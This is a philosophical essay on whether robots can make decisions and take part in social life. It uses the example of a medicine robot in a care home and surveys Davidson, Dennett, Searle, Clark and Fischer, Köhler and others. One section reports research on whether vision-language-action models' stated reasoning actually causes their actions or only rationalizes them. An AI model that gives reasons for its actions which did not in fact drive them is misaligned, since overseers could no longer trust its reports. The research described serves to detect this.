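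Donald Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason for an action but do it for a different one. Suppose the nurse has seen the wrong label and also dislikes the resident. Either would give her a reason to hold back the cup, and she may cite the label when she acted out of dislike. Davidson concluded that the reason for which someone acts is the one that causes the action, where a reason consists of a desire or similar attitude together with a belief about how to satisfy it. But a reason can cause what someone does without making it intentional. In Davidson's example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that he lets go. His desire caused the fall, but he did not drop the man intentionally. The reason has to cause the action in the right way, and philosophers still disagree about what that way is.

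In the 1980s, Michael Bratman argued that intentions can't be reduced to desires and beliefs. He held that an intention is part of a plan and settles the question of what to do. A nurse who intends to ring the pharmacy in the morning stops weighing whether to ring, works out what she needs for the call, and rejects other plans that would conflict with it. Promises and joint action depend on intentions of this kind.

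### Four demands of rising strength

"Making its own decisions" can therefore mean several things. The manufacturer might sell the medicine robot in two versions. In the rule version, a programmer wrote one line that keeps the gripper shut if the code on the cup differs from the code in the record. In the trained version, a large learned model takes in the camera picture, the record and what people say, and scores several possible movements. The robot then carries out the one with the highest score. Both versions would have withheld the cup that night.

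The weakest requirement is that the robot pursue a goal, changing its behaviour as needed to reach some outcome. Zaykova reports that Barandiaran and colleagues define a minimal agent in roughly this way, as a unified entity, distinct from its environment, that does something by itself in accordance with a goal or norm. Their definition does not require mental states, and it includes bacteria. Both versions of the robot meet this requirement in the corridor, where they steer round a trolley to reach the next door. At the door, the rule version no longer pursues a goal, because its gripper stays shut whether or not this achieves any purpose. Pursuing a goal can hardly be enough to make something a participant, since a thermostat does so when it keeps the lounge at 21 degrees, and nobody thinks it takes part in the social life there.

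A stronger requirement is that the robot represent its situation and plan. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) says a belief is any state of a system that represents how the world is, and a desire is any state that represents an outcome to be brought about or ranks several outcomes. The rule version's record of who takes which pills is a kind of representation, but the robot never compares possible futures. Machines like the trained version already exist. *MolmoAct* (2025) describes a robot model that receives an instruction, then predicts the depth of the scene, the path it will follow, and the motor commands, in that order. Some software agents also plan daily life. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), the agents that Park and colleagues created for a setting called Smallville are given written backstories with occupations, relationships and goals, and they choose how to behave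 by observing, reflecting and planning.

Whether a robot acts toward a person depends on what it plans. MolmoAct plans a route through space. A robot that brings a resident his medicine could plan perfectly how to keep the cup level without representing anybody as at risk from the pills. Withholding the cup would be something the robot did to or for the resident only if its plan concerned him.

Researchers also dispute whether large language models have beliefs. Critics describe these models as "stochastic parrots", whose outputs merely fit statistical patterns and vary with the wording of the question. List sides with Levinstein and Herrmann, who treat the question as largely empirical and think that a model's internal states could come to function as beliefs, because an accurate picture of the world helps with prediction. List also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that language models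 had learned representations of space and time that held up across different prompts. These representations are at most evidence of beliefs, and do not show that the models have the desires that intentional action also requires.

The robot must also respond to reasons, which means acting differently when the balance of reasons for and against an action changes. Under List's test for control over an action, an internal state makes the difference to the action if the system would not have acted that way without the state, and would still have acted that way with it in similar circumstances.

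The rule version passes this test too easily. Its gripper opens when the codes match and stays shut when they differ, but the mismatch is only a trigger. The gripper stays shut even if the pharmacy has changed its label format or the resident will have a seizure without his pills, and nothing anyone says makes a difference. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* attributes to Purves, Jenkins and others the view that robots cannot appreciate reasons because they will only ever follow pre-programmed rules. This view fits the rule version well. The trained version might do better. If the nurse tells it that the labels changed this morning, and it then checks the name on the cup and hands it over, its behaviour, at least, has tracked a reason.

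List would exclude the rule version for a different reason. He doesn't treat a thermostat or a chess computer as a choosing agent, because one can explain what either does just as well, and more simply, without mentioning choice. Likewise, the scanner, the comparison and the gripper explain everything the rule version did. He thinks it may be warranted to ascribe choice to a system that is too complex to explain in this way in practice. Complexity can't be sufficient, though, since a storm is also too complex to follow molecule by molecule, and nobody explains it by ascribing beliefs to it. An intentional explanation must also help predict what the system will do. For example, if the trained version was trying to keep the wrong pills from a resident, one would expect it to alert the nurse next.

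The strongest requirement is that the robot have ends of its own. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, divide this requirement into authenticity and competency. Authenticity requires that the values on which an agent acts are genuinely its own and do not result from manipulation or oppression. Competency requires skills and attitudes such as critical reflection and self-respect. The agent also needs a decent range of options, which is missing in Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit who can choose only whether to drink his drop of water now or later. Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, illustrate the requirement with a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After some years of bloodshed, he begins to have doubts,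 goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist. They wonder whether anyone can even imagine a similar change in a robot, such as one that gets bored with factory work and takes up maths.

Neither version of the medicine robot comes close to critically endorsing its values. But weak social subjecthood can't require that, because a four-year-old who passes round the biscuits and refuses one to her brother is plainly taking part without having critically endorsed hers. Responding to reasons is a more plausible requirement, and the residents' behaviour suggests why. Telling someone off means giving them a reason, and there is a point in doing so only if they can take it into account. It is therefore pointless for a resident to tell off the rule version, but there is a point in telling off the trained version if it can adjust to what he tells it.

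### Whether the stated reason moved the robot

If someone asks the trained version why it held back the cup, it may answer that the label does not match the record. Davidson's question about the nurse then applies to the robot. Roboticists have begun to test this question with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and verbal instructions into movements. Some of these models write out their reasoning before producing a movement.

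Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call such reasoning functional if it improves what the robot does, and faithful if it reflects the process that actually selects the action. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. The team compared two stages of a driving model, one trained on annotated examples and a later one trained further on goals such as staying close to an expert's path. For 200 driving scenes, an annotator judged whether the two stages gave substantially different reasoning and whether each piece of reasoning fitted the scene. The later stage often chose a better path even where its reasoning was no better or worse than before. But its steering improved most reliably where its reasoning had also improved, so the reasoning may have influenced the steering. Foutter and colleagues call the link weak and inconclusive,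 and a sample of this size could hardly support a stronger conclusion.

A better test is to change the image or the stated reasoning and check whether the action changes to match. If a car's stated reason for changing lanes is a fallen tree, experimenters can edit the tree out of the picture, and the car should then drive straight on. They can also replace "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the reasoning, and a car that acts on its reasoning should turn right, whatever the picture shows. One could try both on the medicine robot, first correcting the label in its camera image, then changing the sentence while leaving the image alone.

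Foutter and colleagues also trained a critic model, Pinocchio, to check whether the description fits the scene, the justification fits the description, and the decision and path follow from these. Using its scores as a training reward raised faithfulness by 4% and 18% over two other training methods. The planner also responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading model to altered versions of rare scenes. The team points out that such checks are limited, because each step of the text may fit the next even when a process that bypasses the text produces the action. The reasoning is then a rationalization, like the nurse's talk of labels.

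In one simulated robot, the written reasoning clearly steered the action. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports an experiment that corrupted the robot's instruction but substituted the reasoning it writes when the instruction is correct. This restored 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the corruption. Even when the reasoning steers the action, the movement may fail. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes a gap between a robot's written plan and the result of its movements, as when a robot announces that it is keeping the cup back and then drops it.

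People also misreport their reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who, choosing between identical pairs of stockings, tended to pick the pair on the right and then explained their choice by its quality. Nobody would conclude from this mistake that the shoppers never act for reasons. The intentional account requires only that the robot acted for some reason of its own, and an inaccurate report does not rule that out. However, unreliable reports matter more for the trained robot, because its stated reason is a large part of the evidence, whereas for people there is a lifetime of other evidence.

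### Dennett's predictions and Searle's room

Even if the label did influence the robot's behavior, it is a separate question whether the robot's internal state was *about* the label, as the nurse's thought was. Philosophers call this aboutness "intentionality", a confusing word because it covers beliefs and fears as well as intentions.

One can predict a chess program's moves from its circuits or its design, but it is usually easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Daniel Dennett called this last method the intentional stance. He defined an intentional system as anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way, a definition List quotes. By this definition, the trained medicine robot has beliefs if ascribing beliefs to it predicts its behavior well enough.

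List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He prefers to treat the success of intentional explanations as evidence of a capacity that the system has independently of them, much as a driving licence indicates that someone can drive but does not give them the ability. On his view, the residents could predict the robot well by ascribing beliefs to it and still be wrong that it had any.

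John Searle rejected the whole approach in 1980 with his Chinese Room argument. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other symbols. People outside pass in questions and get back fluent answers, although the man understands neither. Searle argued that a computer running a program also handles symbols without understanding them. Its symbols have only derived intentionality, which means they refer to things because people use them that way, just as the ink on a pill label names a resident. A mind has original intentionality, which doesn't depend on anyone else's interpretation.

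*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) applies this line of thought to large language models and argues that their intentionality is derived, that they do not own their outputs as commitments, and that reasons do not guide them. Keshet is right that sampling, the random element in how such a model picks its next word, is not choice. A robot that withheld the cup because of a die roll would not have decided anything. But a real choice can be perfectly predictable, as when List chooses a drink without alcohol and his friends know in advance that he will.

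Keshet also argues that probabilistic mappings from inputs to outputs fully characterize how these models operate. List answers arguments of this type by saying that a full description at one level does not make a description at another level false. A person is made up of neurons and electrochemical signals, but it can still be true that she voted for a party because of its policies. He applies the same reasoning to whether an agent could have acted differently. The exact state of the robot's chips may have determined what it would do at the door, but a description of its goals and options leaves open whether it hands over the cup.

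Original intentionality is also harder to find in people than it seems. Dennett argued that human purposes are derived too, because natural selection, which has no purposes, shaped human brains. A follower of Searle can reply that this explains how minds arose but not what they now contain. Neither side has found a test the other accepts.

Some philosophers attribute meaning to words without assuming a mind behind them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses Grindrod, who borrows Ruth Millikan's theory that a linguistic form has intentionality when it performs its function by way of a mapping onto the world. Grindrod holds that language models exploit such a mapping. The survey objects that this would not settle whether a model does the mapping intentionally, and it finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality or the forms of agency that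 people attribute to them. The distinction between meaningful output and intentional action is sound, since a label printer produces meaningful words without intending to.

The intentional account is compatible with both Dennett's view and Searle's. On Dennett's view, robots can gradually come to participate as they become more complex. Using the account to exclude every programmed robot permanently requires Searle's premise or something like it, which is far more disputed than the idea that participants act.

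### A lower bar and a higher one

Many roboticists leave intention out of their accounts of social agency. In *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, Jackson and Williams (2021) found the terms "social agency" or "social agent" in at least 45 papers from one conference series between 2011 and 2020, often without a definition. They propose that a social agent is any agent capable of social action at some level of abstraction. They adopt three criteria for agency, which Formosa and colleagues trace to Floridi and Sanders. Interactivity means that a system perceives and responds to its environment, autonomy means that it can act without constant outside direction, and adaptability means that experience changes how it behaves.

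A level of abstraction is the set of features that an observer takes into account. A resident sees a machine that comes to the door without being called, answers her and uses her name a week after she told it, so at her level the robot meets all three criteria. A programmer who reads the rule version's code sees a fixed procedure that stores a new name as another entry in a table, and at that level the robot is not adaptable. Whether the robot is an agent therefore depends on the level at which the question is asked.

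Jackson and Williams define social action through "face", a term from politeness theory for, roughly, a person's public self-image and wish to act unhindered. An action is social if it affirms someone's face, as greeting a resident by name does, or threatens it, as refusing him his pills in front of the neighbours does. They leave the robot's beliefs and desires out of the definition because roboticists use the term whether or not robots can have any. They do require a social agent to be able to adapt its conduct to what happens in an interaction. This excludes dolls and axes, whereas another theorist, Pollini, had suggested that imagination can turn almost anything into a temporary social agent.

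Jackson and Williams's definition in effect rejects step 2. It works well for comparing experiments, but it is too broad as an account of participation. A supermarket checkout that loudly announces an unexpected item in the bagging area threatens the shopper's face, and it would count as a social agent if it could also learn a little. And because Jackson and Williams designed the definition to match how their colleagues already talk, it can't be used to show that this usage is right.

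Formosa and colleagues start from the same three criteria and conclude that current AI systems lack even basic agency, although a bacterium has it. They argue that the bacterium continually adjusts itself to stay alive, while AI systems optimize objectives that someone else specified. Yet the bacterium did not choose survival as its goal either. They seem to have added a requirement that an agent have goals of its own to what they present as the minimal standard. They also object that language models cannot learn from experience as it happens, but this objection would not apply to a robot that kept learning while in use.

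In *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, Sullins (2006) takes a middle position. He thinks that a robot can be a moral agent without being a person if it is significantly autonomous from its programmers and operators, if one can explain its behaviour only by ascribing to it an intention to do good or harm, and if it behaves as though it understood a responsibility to someone else. A robot that just follows rules fails the second condition, because its rules explain its behaviour without any reference to intention.

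The most demanding standard comes from Kant. In *A Kantian Perspective on Robot Ethics*, Benossi and Bernecker (2024) first set aside two familiar arguments against robots as moral agents. One is that robots lack emotions, but psychopaths can be responsible for what they do despite a defective emotional life. The other is that robots lack free will. They answer this with an example in the style of Harry Frankfurt, in which Black can manipulate Jones's brain and will make him kill Smith if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides on his own to kill Smith, so Black never steps in. Jones could not have avoided the killing, but many philosophers hold him responsible. A robot that could not have acted otherwise might then be responsible too.

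On the Kantian view, robots are not moral agents because they do not govern themselves. A moral agent must have access to the moral law and a will that is autonomous in Kant's sense, and it must act from duty, not merely do what duty requires. Roboticists call a machine autonomous if it can use what it perceives and does not rely wholly on knowledge supplied in advance. Both versions of the medicine robot are autonomous in that sense but not in Kant's. As Zaykova summarizes the argument, the moral law does not get its binding force from robots, so even a robot with an inner life and built-in moral norms would not be a moral agent.

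Benossi and Bernecker's standard is meant for moral agency and would be much too high as a test of weak social subjecthood. A small child doesn't grasp the moral law, but other people can already quarrel and make up with the child. A robot that fails Kant's test is therefore not a moral agent of the highest kind, but it may still be a social subject in the weak sense.

### Ends that engineers installed

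In their main argument, Hakli and Mäkelä suppose that engineers could give a robot every capacity that moral agency requires, including consciousness, emotions and critical reflection on its values. They claim that the robot might still not be autonomous, because of how it came to have these capacities. They also defend this position in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

The argument rests on a story by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works twelve hours a day at philosophy and loves it. Her equally talented colleague Beth has, after careful reflection, long valued many things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he hires brainwashers, who secretly replace her values with Ann's. Beth now works as hard as Ann, enjoys it as much and would defend her way of life just as well. Mele judges that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. They no longer differ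 psychologically in any relevant respect, so the difference must lie in their histories. According to Hakli and Mäkelä, programming a robot is closer to what happened to Beth than to how Ann grew up.

The standard reply is that other people, genes and circumstances shape everyone. Hakli and Mäkelä accept this but say the kind of influence matters. Following Mele, they count a value as compelled if the agent cannot voluntarily get rid of it and did not arrange to have it. This includes values the agent had before it had any control over its mental life, as if a devil had created the agent with those values. The source of a compelled value need not be another agent.

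A definition this wide also applies to people. A baby is born with hunger, curiosity and an attachment to whoever feeds it, and it neither chose these drives nor can get rid of them. If they don't undermine its autonomy as an adult, it must be because the adult can revise so much else, as the mercenary did. A robot that could revise its values as thoroughly would then be no less autonomous, whoever had supplied its starting point. The objection from history therefore reduces to the demand that the robot have ends of its own.

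Biggs argues that nobody wrote what a trained robot does. He compares a social robot to a child who grows up under strict instructions, and says the robot later develops frameworks of judgement that the programmer did not put there. In his view, the programmer is then "innocent, or at best merely an accomplice". Hakli and Mäkelä answer that learning needs a motive. A robot that learns by reinforcement needs a reward function, which engineers install to score its results. Hakli and Mäkelä regard this function as a value that the robot cannot shed.

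This answer confuses the reward function with the dispositions that training produces. The reward function scores the robot during training, but engineers can leave it out of the finished machine, which then acts on its learned dispositions. These may differ from what the engineers wanted. However, Biggs needs to show more than that nobody wrote them. Nobody designed the pattern of cracks in a ceiling either, and that pattern isn't the ceiling's decision. Learned behaviour is the robot's own in the relevant sense only if the robot can also assess and correct it.

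The objection fails more clearly when applied to participation in society. After the brainwashing, Beth still teaches, argues with Ann and lets down students who were counting on her. Perhaps one should not blame her for neglecting her friends, but she has not left society. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people shaped by an oppressive upbringing, and those people also remain part of social life. A history of manipulation may affect whether someone is fit to be blamed, which is what Hakli and Mäkelä are discussing, but it does not turn that person's actions into mere movements.

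Where a robot's reasons come from is a separate question from where its values come from. Fabio Tollon, in Hungarian Philosophical Review's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), discusses Deborah Johnson's view that a search engine's "reasons" remain tied to the intentions of the people who programmed it. If the robot follows a programmed rule, the full explanation for why its gripper stayed shut is that a programmer wanted to prevent mix-ups and the robot carried out her policy. If the robot was trained instead, the explanation might have to include something it learned at the door that no engineer had considered.

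Another objection is that such machines act only when someone starts them. List quotes Nyholm's view that they act in collaborations that humans initiate, supervise and manage. The medicine robot, for example, starts its round because the staff scheduled it. List replies that a system can choose during its active phases and lie dormant in between, like a hibernating animal. A schedule does not rule out choices during the round, since night nurses also work to a rota.

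### Why people see intention in robots

People readily describe robots as if they had intentions. Zaykova recalls the robot tortoises that Walter built in the 1940s, which had lamps and light sensors and seemed to dance with each other. Jackson and Williams cite work by Nass and colleagues on people who apply rules of politeness to computers despite knowing that computers have no feelings. They also report that Levin and colleagues found that people at first distinguish sharply between humans and machines, and treat their agency as similar only after further thought, for example when a robot defies their expectations. How naturally the robot moves and how lonely the observer is also make a difference.

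Serena Marchesi and colleagues developed the InStance test to measure this tendency. Participants look at short picture sequences of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, and move a slider between a mechanical and a mental explanation of what it is doing. In the original study, answers leaned somewhat towards the mechanical explanation on average, but people preferred the mental one in some scenarios. Sam Thellman and colleagues reviewed 155 studies and found that people generally attribute mental states to robots more than to computers and less than to humans. People's questionnaire answers sometimes conflict with what their behaviour or brain activity suggests.

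These answers are hard to interpret because the test records only the position of the slider. A person who moves it towards "wants" may believe that iCub has desires, may be playing along as one does with a cartoon character, or may be using the word as shorthand for a state of the program.

Even a sincere belief that the robot has intentions would not show that it has them. In Zaykova's example, an operator in another room controls a robot remotely, and people who don't know this may credit the robot with a rich inner life. If the robot that held back the cup were controlled this way, the operator would have made that decision. The residents would make the same attributions whether they were facing the trained version, the rule version or a remotely controlled robot.

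Dennett and List judge the attributions by how well they work. Researchers could ask one group of staff to predict what the robot will do from its supposed goals, and another to predict it from the service manual, in situations new to both groups. If the first group did clearly better than the second with the trained version but no better with the rule version, this would be some evidence that only the trained version makes decisions, though it would not convince a follower of Searle.

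## Whether a status without intention is empty

Suppose an engineer shows the residents the one line of code that keeps the rule version's gripper shut, and they still greet the robot every evening. On the strict relational account, the robot is still a participant. A critic will say the residents have made it a participant in name only. The objection has four steps.

1. A participant in social life does something in its relations with others.
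2. A robot without intentions does nothing in this sense. It only occasions what people do, as rain occasions the opening of umbrellas.
3. So everything social in the relation comes from the people.
4. So the robot's "status" describes the people and adds nothing about the robot.

*How could you even ask that?* (Elder, 2020) gives good grounds for step 1. A few moving triangles can make people feel that someone is there, but Elder argues that a real relationship means opening oneself to another's point of view, which is difficult if the other has none. She cites Freya Mathews, who values life with pets partly because an animal doesn't share its owner's goals and so lets the owner see how odd those goals might look from outside. A resident's cat can do this for him. Elder accepts that things without a point of view can still matter morally, including works of art, keepsakes and the sacred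 objects of other people's religions, though none of them is a person.

The move from step 3 to step 4 is weaker. When a man dies abroad, his wife at home becomes a widow, although nothing in her has changed. Her widowhood is still a fact about her, and it affects her pension. A robot's status can likewise be a fact about the robot even if it comes wholly from other people. The critic therefore has to say what is wrong with such a status, and critics tend to conflate three objections.

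People who call a robot's status empty may mean that it is fictional, because people only pretend that the robot takes part. They may mean that it is arbitrary, because nothing about the robot limits what could receive the status. Or they may mean that it makes no practical difference, so that a full description of what people feel and do would be complete without mentioning it. One of these charges can apply to a status without the others. Hamlet's status as a prince is fictional but not arbitrary, since a reader who calls him a baker is wrong. The side of the road on which a country drives is arbitrary but real. A government can really grant an honorary title that changes nothing.

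### A loved puppet and an ignored robot

A hypothetical children's ward has a mechanical bear that plays twelve recorded lines in a fixed order. The children save it a chair at breakfast, introduce it to new patients and refuse to start a story without it. Under the strict relational account, the bear is a participant, but most people will feel that this conclusion is mistaken.

The bear has only part of a social status. A porter is not allowed to throw it out, but nobody expects anything of it. When its battery dies before the story, the children complain to the nurse. They have given it a protected place on the ward, but it doesn't take part in what happens there. A relationalist could imagine a stranger ward where the children demand explanations from the bear itself. The practice would soon break down, because the bear would answer every demand with its next line. So people can't confer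 just any status on just any object, which partly answers the charge of arbitrariness. But the limit here comes from what the bear can do, and the strict account said that people's treatment was enough to confer a status.

A warehouse robot might work at night among other machines, comparing routes, putting off a small order to finish an urgent one, and making a new plan when a shelf collapses. Nobody would greet it, and the day shift would just find the parcels stacked. Such a robot makes decisions by any standard that a robot could plausibly meet, but it has no relationship with any person.

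The intentional account says only that a participant must make decisions, so this case doesn't refute it. But the case does show that decisions are not enough, and a defender must say what else is needed. Perhaps the robot must act towards people. Suppose it learns that a cleaner comes through at four each morning, and it keeps an aisle clear for her, but she never notices. If this makes the robot a participant, participation can be as one-sided as the children's love for the bear. It seems more natural to say that the cleaner must at least be able to notice and respond. The intentional account then includes a relational condition. Since decisions that nobody encounters add no more to social life than unreturned affection does, the emptiness objection applies to both accounts.

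An imaginary friend is a harder case for the relationalist than the robot bear. A family may set a place for a girl's invisible companion and wait for him before driving off. He has the relationships that the relationalist says confer status, but he doesn't exist, so there is nothing to bear the status. The relationalist can accept this, but a similar problem arises for the robot. The children on the ward love a brave bear who is afraid of needles, and that bear doesn't exist either, only an object made of cloth, a motor and a loudspeaker.

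A person decides what a remotely controlled robot says and does. Clark and Fischer (2022), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, describe a study in which children aged 3 to 10 in a hospital met Huggable, a bear-like robot. A specialist in children's care used the robot to get them to chat, sing and play games. Some children met the moving robot, some saw it on video, and others met the same robot without movement. Those who saw it move, in person or on video, expressed more joy and less sadness in what they said. On the intentional account, the specialist was the one interacting with the children, and she used Huggable like a telephone. That is surely right about who decided what to say, but the children did not relate to her as a caller relates to the person at the other end.

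### Whether the robot only depicts a participant

Clark and Fischer develop the charge of fiction most fully. They ask why people talk to social robots as if to people or pets while knowing that the robots are machines. They answer that a social robot depicts a social agent, as a statue or a hand puppet does. Anyone looking at Michelangelo's *David* can attend to the marble, to the statue, or to the warrior about to fight Goliath. Similarly, Honda's humanoid robot Asimo is a machine, a prop, and the character the prop depicts. Viewers of a film imagine themselves in another place, whereas people watching a robot or puppet imagine the character in the room with them. People who play along engage with this character while remaining aware of the prop.

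In one recorded conversation, a robot called Smooth said "Cheers!" in English to three Danish adults. One of them, whom Clark and Fischer call Beth, answered "Cheers" and raised her glass, although the robot had no arms. Then she turned to a companion and spoke Danish in front of the robot, which would have been very rude to an English-speaking guest. People also differ in whether they respond to a robot's greeting at all. In one laboratory study 97% did, compared with 78% in the lobby of a concert hall and only 40% in a study with a robotic wheelchair. These robots and settings differed in many ways, so the figures show only that responding is optional. They don't show that it is pretence, since people also walk past human beings who greet them in lobbies.

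In one laboratory study, 90 children and teenagers aged 9 to 15 answered questions about Robovie, a humanoid robot, after spending about fifteen minutes with it. Sixty per cent said that it had feelings, and 89% said that a person could sell it. Asked whether it was a living being, 14% said yes, 48% said no and 38% wouldn't commit themselves. Clark and Fischer explain the apparent contradiction by saying that "Robovie" can mean either the machine, which someone can sell, or the character, who has feelings. But the answers are consistent without this distinction, because people sell dogs, which also have feelings. The participants may have thought of Robovie as something like a pet.

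Malle and Zhao (2023) point out that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots *are* depictions and sometimes that people *take* them for depictions. The second, psychological claim is the greater threat to the relational account, because if the residents only pretend that the medicine robot takes part, they don't relate to it as a participant, and the robot fails the account's own test. A relationalist therefore needs at least some dealings with robots that aren't pretence, and several critics think there are plenty. *On depicting social agents*, Clark and Fischer's (2023) reply to commentaries, reports Seibt's objection to the assumption that people always experience social robots as depictions, and the suggestion by Förster, Broz and Neerincx that robots form a separate category of beings in people's minds.

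Other critics insist that people treat robots as real social agents. Clark and Fischer answer that saying people "see" a robot as a real agent implies that it isn't one. This doesn't follow, since patients see their doctor as a real doctor, and usually she is. Clark and Fischer also define a genuine social agent as a living being that can interact socially with humans. No robot meets that definition, whatever it decides and however people treat it, so the definition can't help settle which of the two accounts is right.

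The critics' other main reply is that people's dealings with robots have real effects, including real emotions. Clark and Fischer accept this and say their theory predicts it. In a study they cite, 150 women watched a five-minute clip from the film *Steel Magnolias*, in which a mother speaks at her daughter's funeral. About a fifth of them cried, although the death was fictional. Real effects therefore show that a conferred status can make a practical difference, but the status could still be a fiction.

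A better answer to that charge starts from Clark and Fischer's concession that a depicted character can do real things, and that a skilful enough Asimo could run, pass and score in a real football match. But Hamlet can't pour a drink for someone in the front row; only the actor can. Likewise, if a real ball reaches a real teammate, the machine must have sent it there, rather than the character it depicts. Calling the robot a depiction still leaves open whether the machine intentionally passed the ball or only propelled it.

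Depicting something is also compatible with being it. According to *Who's there?*, another of the commentaries, all social interaction involves depicting social roles, because people also have limited social competence. The night nurse puts on a nurse's manner at the door, and she is a nurse. A chess queen depicts a monarch who doesn't exist, but its power to move diagonally is real among people playing chess. A robot could likewise depict an imaginary attendant and also have real standing in a community's practices, through what philosophers call a status function. The attendant's kindness and good manners are fictional, but it doesn't follow that the robot's status on the corridor is too.

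### Moral status "on the cheap"

Köhler (2023), in *Can We Have Moral Status for Robots on the Cheap?*, argues that philosophers can't settle the status of robots without first settling what a mind is, though many hope to. He examines two views that attempt this, the relational view and John Danaher's ethical behaviourism. Danaher holds that if a robot performs roughly like a being that people agree has significant moral status, they should give the robot the same status. He presents this as a claim about evidence for moral status, but he also says that what goes on inside the robot doesn't matter ethically.

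Ethical behaviourism handles the ward's bear well, because its twelve lines in a fixed order don't match anyone's performance, however much the children love them. Köhler's counterexample performs much better. A person meets only finitely many distinguishable inputs in a lifetime, so in principle someone could list them all with the person's responses and put the list on a chip. A body controlled by this chip would be the person's "Blockhead twin". If a boulder were about to crush either the person or the twin, it seems obvious that we should save the person, and Köhler thinks the best explanation is that the twin has no mind.

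Danaher can reply that behaviour, as he uses the word, includes the observable workings of the brain, which the twin lacks. But then a being has moral status in exactly the cases where functionalists would say it has a mind. Functionalism defines mental states by what causes them, what they cause and how they interact. Köhler therefore turns to a standard objection to functionalism, in which everyone on Earth plays the part of one neuron, phoning other people according to a list of instructions, and the whole network controls a robot body that behaves like a human being. Most people would shut down this "Global Brain" rather than kill a human. Functionalists answer that the network only seems mindless because of its size, and that a microbe-sized observer inside a human head would make the same mistake. Köhler argues that people's judgements about moral status follow their judgements about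 minds, since anyone who accepts the functionalists' answer will also start to worry about shutting the network down.

Köhler interprets the relational view by analogy with some theories of colour, on which a thing is red because it looks red to suitable observers in suitable conditions. Similarly, a robot would have moral status because it arouses moral regard. At the end of the Robovie sessions, an adult ordered the robot into a closet, and it protested that the closet was dark and lonely. A viewer may well feel concern at first. But someone in another room was controlling Robovie, and Köhler expects viewers who learn this to conclude that it deserves no moral consideration. The relationalist can't count every actual response, because then slave owners could remove their slaves' moral status by hardening themselves. Only responses under good conditions can count, and for robots these conditions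 must include that people's sense of other minds is working properly. To tell whether it is, one needs to know which things have minds.

This is a strong argument about moral status, but less of it applies to participation. The boulder case is about whose life matters, and a company takes part in economic life even though nobody would push a child aside to rescue it. Some conferred statuses also survive when people discover that they conferred them by mistake. If the members of a club elect a chair because they wrongly believe she is an accountant, she is still their chair until they remove her. Köhler himself notes that the emotional reaction to Robovie lingers even in people who know about the controller. Clark and Fischer quote owners of the robot dog AIBO who called it a pal or one of the family although they knew it was a machine.

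However, his argument does count against relationalists who treat these feelings as evidence of standing. Köhler cares more about his wedding ring than about identical rings, but he points out that this doesn't make the ring matter for its own sake. The children could love their bear in the same way. The strength of the feeling therefore can't distinguish treating something as a participant from treasuring it.

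### Keeping animals and machines apart

In *Toward Abiozoomorphism in Social Robotics?*, Parviainen and Turja (2021) make a related objection, on behalf of animals, to writers who count social robots as "companion species". Donna Haraway uses this term for the animals and other beings that live with people and shape them. Kerruish, for example, argues that people bond with robotic pets and that each side shapes the other.

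Parviainen and Turja argue that robots don't belong among companion species because they lack intrinsic motivation, the wish to be in someone's company for its own sake. They say people look for this motivation in those they deal with, which is why designers simulate it and users readily see intentions in robots. Humans and other animals have motives of their own, and an uncaged pet can usually leave the room, but a robot wants nothing and can be switched off. They also object to a culture that gives robots birth certificates and honorary citizenship while treating most animals as products.

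Yet they refuse to call social robots mere tools, because these robots can attract and repel people in a way most instruments can't. They propose a new category between the animate and the inanimate, "abiozoomorphism", which joins the Greek for "without life" to the word for giving things animal form. The category lets people acknowledge a robot's lifelike effect without crediting it with intentions.

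Parviainen and Turja's argument is better suited to companionship than to participation. A night nurse may be on the corridor only because of the rota and her wages, but she still takes part in its life. Her motives matter a great deal to a resident who wants a friend, but they don't determine whether she can refuse him something or let him down. Parviainen and Turja's evidence that robots lack motives is also less independent of their conclusion than it seems. They want proof from neuroimaging or from insight into inner mental states, and then observe that robots have no brains or mental states to examine. Requiring neuroimaging rules out robots from the start, and saying that they have no mental states to examine assumes the answer. The argument is stronger for robots that only run preprogrammed content, as many robots now working in care and teaching do.

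Someone who agrees with them about animals can still think it wrong to smash a robot that a patient loves. Coeckelbergh offers a reason, starting from Kant's remarks about a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer work for him. Kant thought the man broke no duty to the dog but damaged his own humane qualities, which he had a duty to other people to exercise. On this view, the dog has *indirect* moral standing, because the reason to spare it comes from the standing of human beings.

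Coeckelbergh thinks any one of four conditions is enough to give a robot the same kind of standing: other people would see someone who harmed it as a bad person, a human has become attached to it, it is a partner in play or work that people have good reason to continue, or there is serious doubt about its standing. None of these requires the robot to have feelings or intentions, and Coeckelbergh says he personally can't see how a robot could have direct standing.

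This reply concedes steps 3 and 4 to the critic, since the status concerns only the people, but shows that the status still makes a practical difference. A new porter who feels nothing for the bear must not throw it away, because the children would suffer. But indirect standing extends easily to other objects. A blind man's white cane is necessary to what he does, so the condition about joint work might cover it too. Coeckelbergh accepts that his arguments apply to ordinary teddy bears and answers that standing comes in degrees. His condition about doubt, however, makes sense only if the robot might have direct standing, because there is no point in being cautious about harming something if only its owner's feelings matter.

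Indirect standing restricts what people may do to the robot but gives nobody a reason to expect anything from it. The porter would wrong the children by throwing the bear out, whereas the bear wrongs no one if it stays silent at story time. Like a keepsake or someone else's religious object, it deserves careful handling but doesn't take part. The relational account can therefore use indirect standing to answer the objection that a conferred status does nothing, though it must accept that this status is less than participation.

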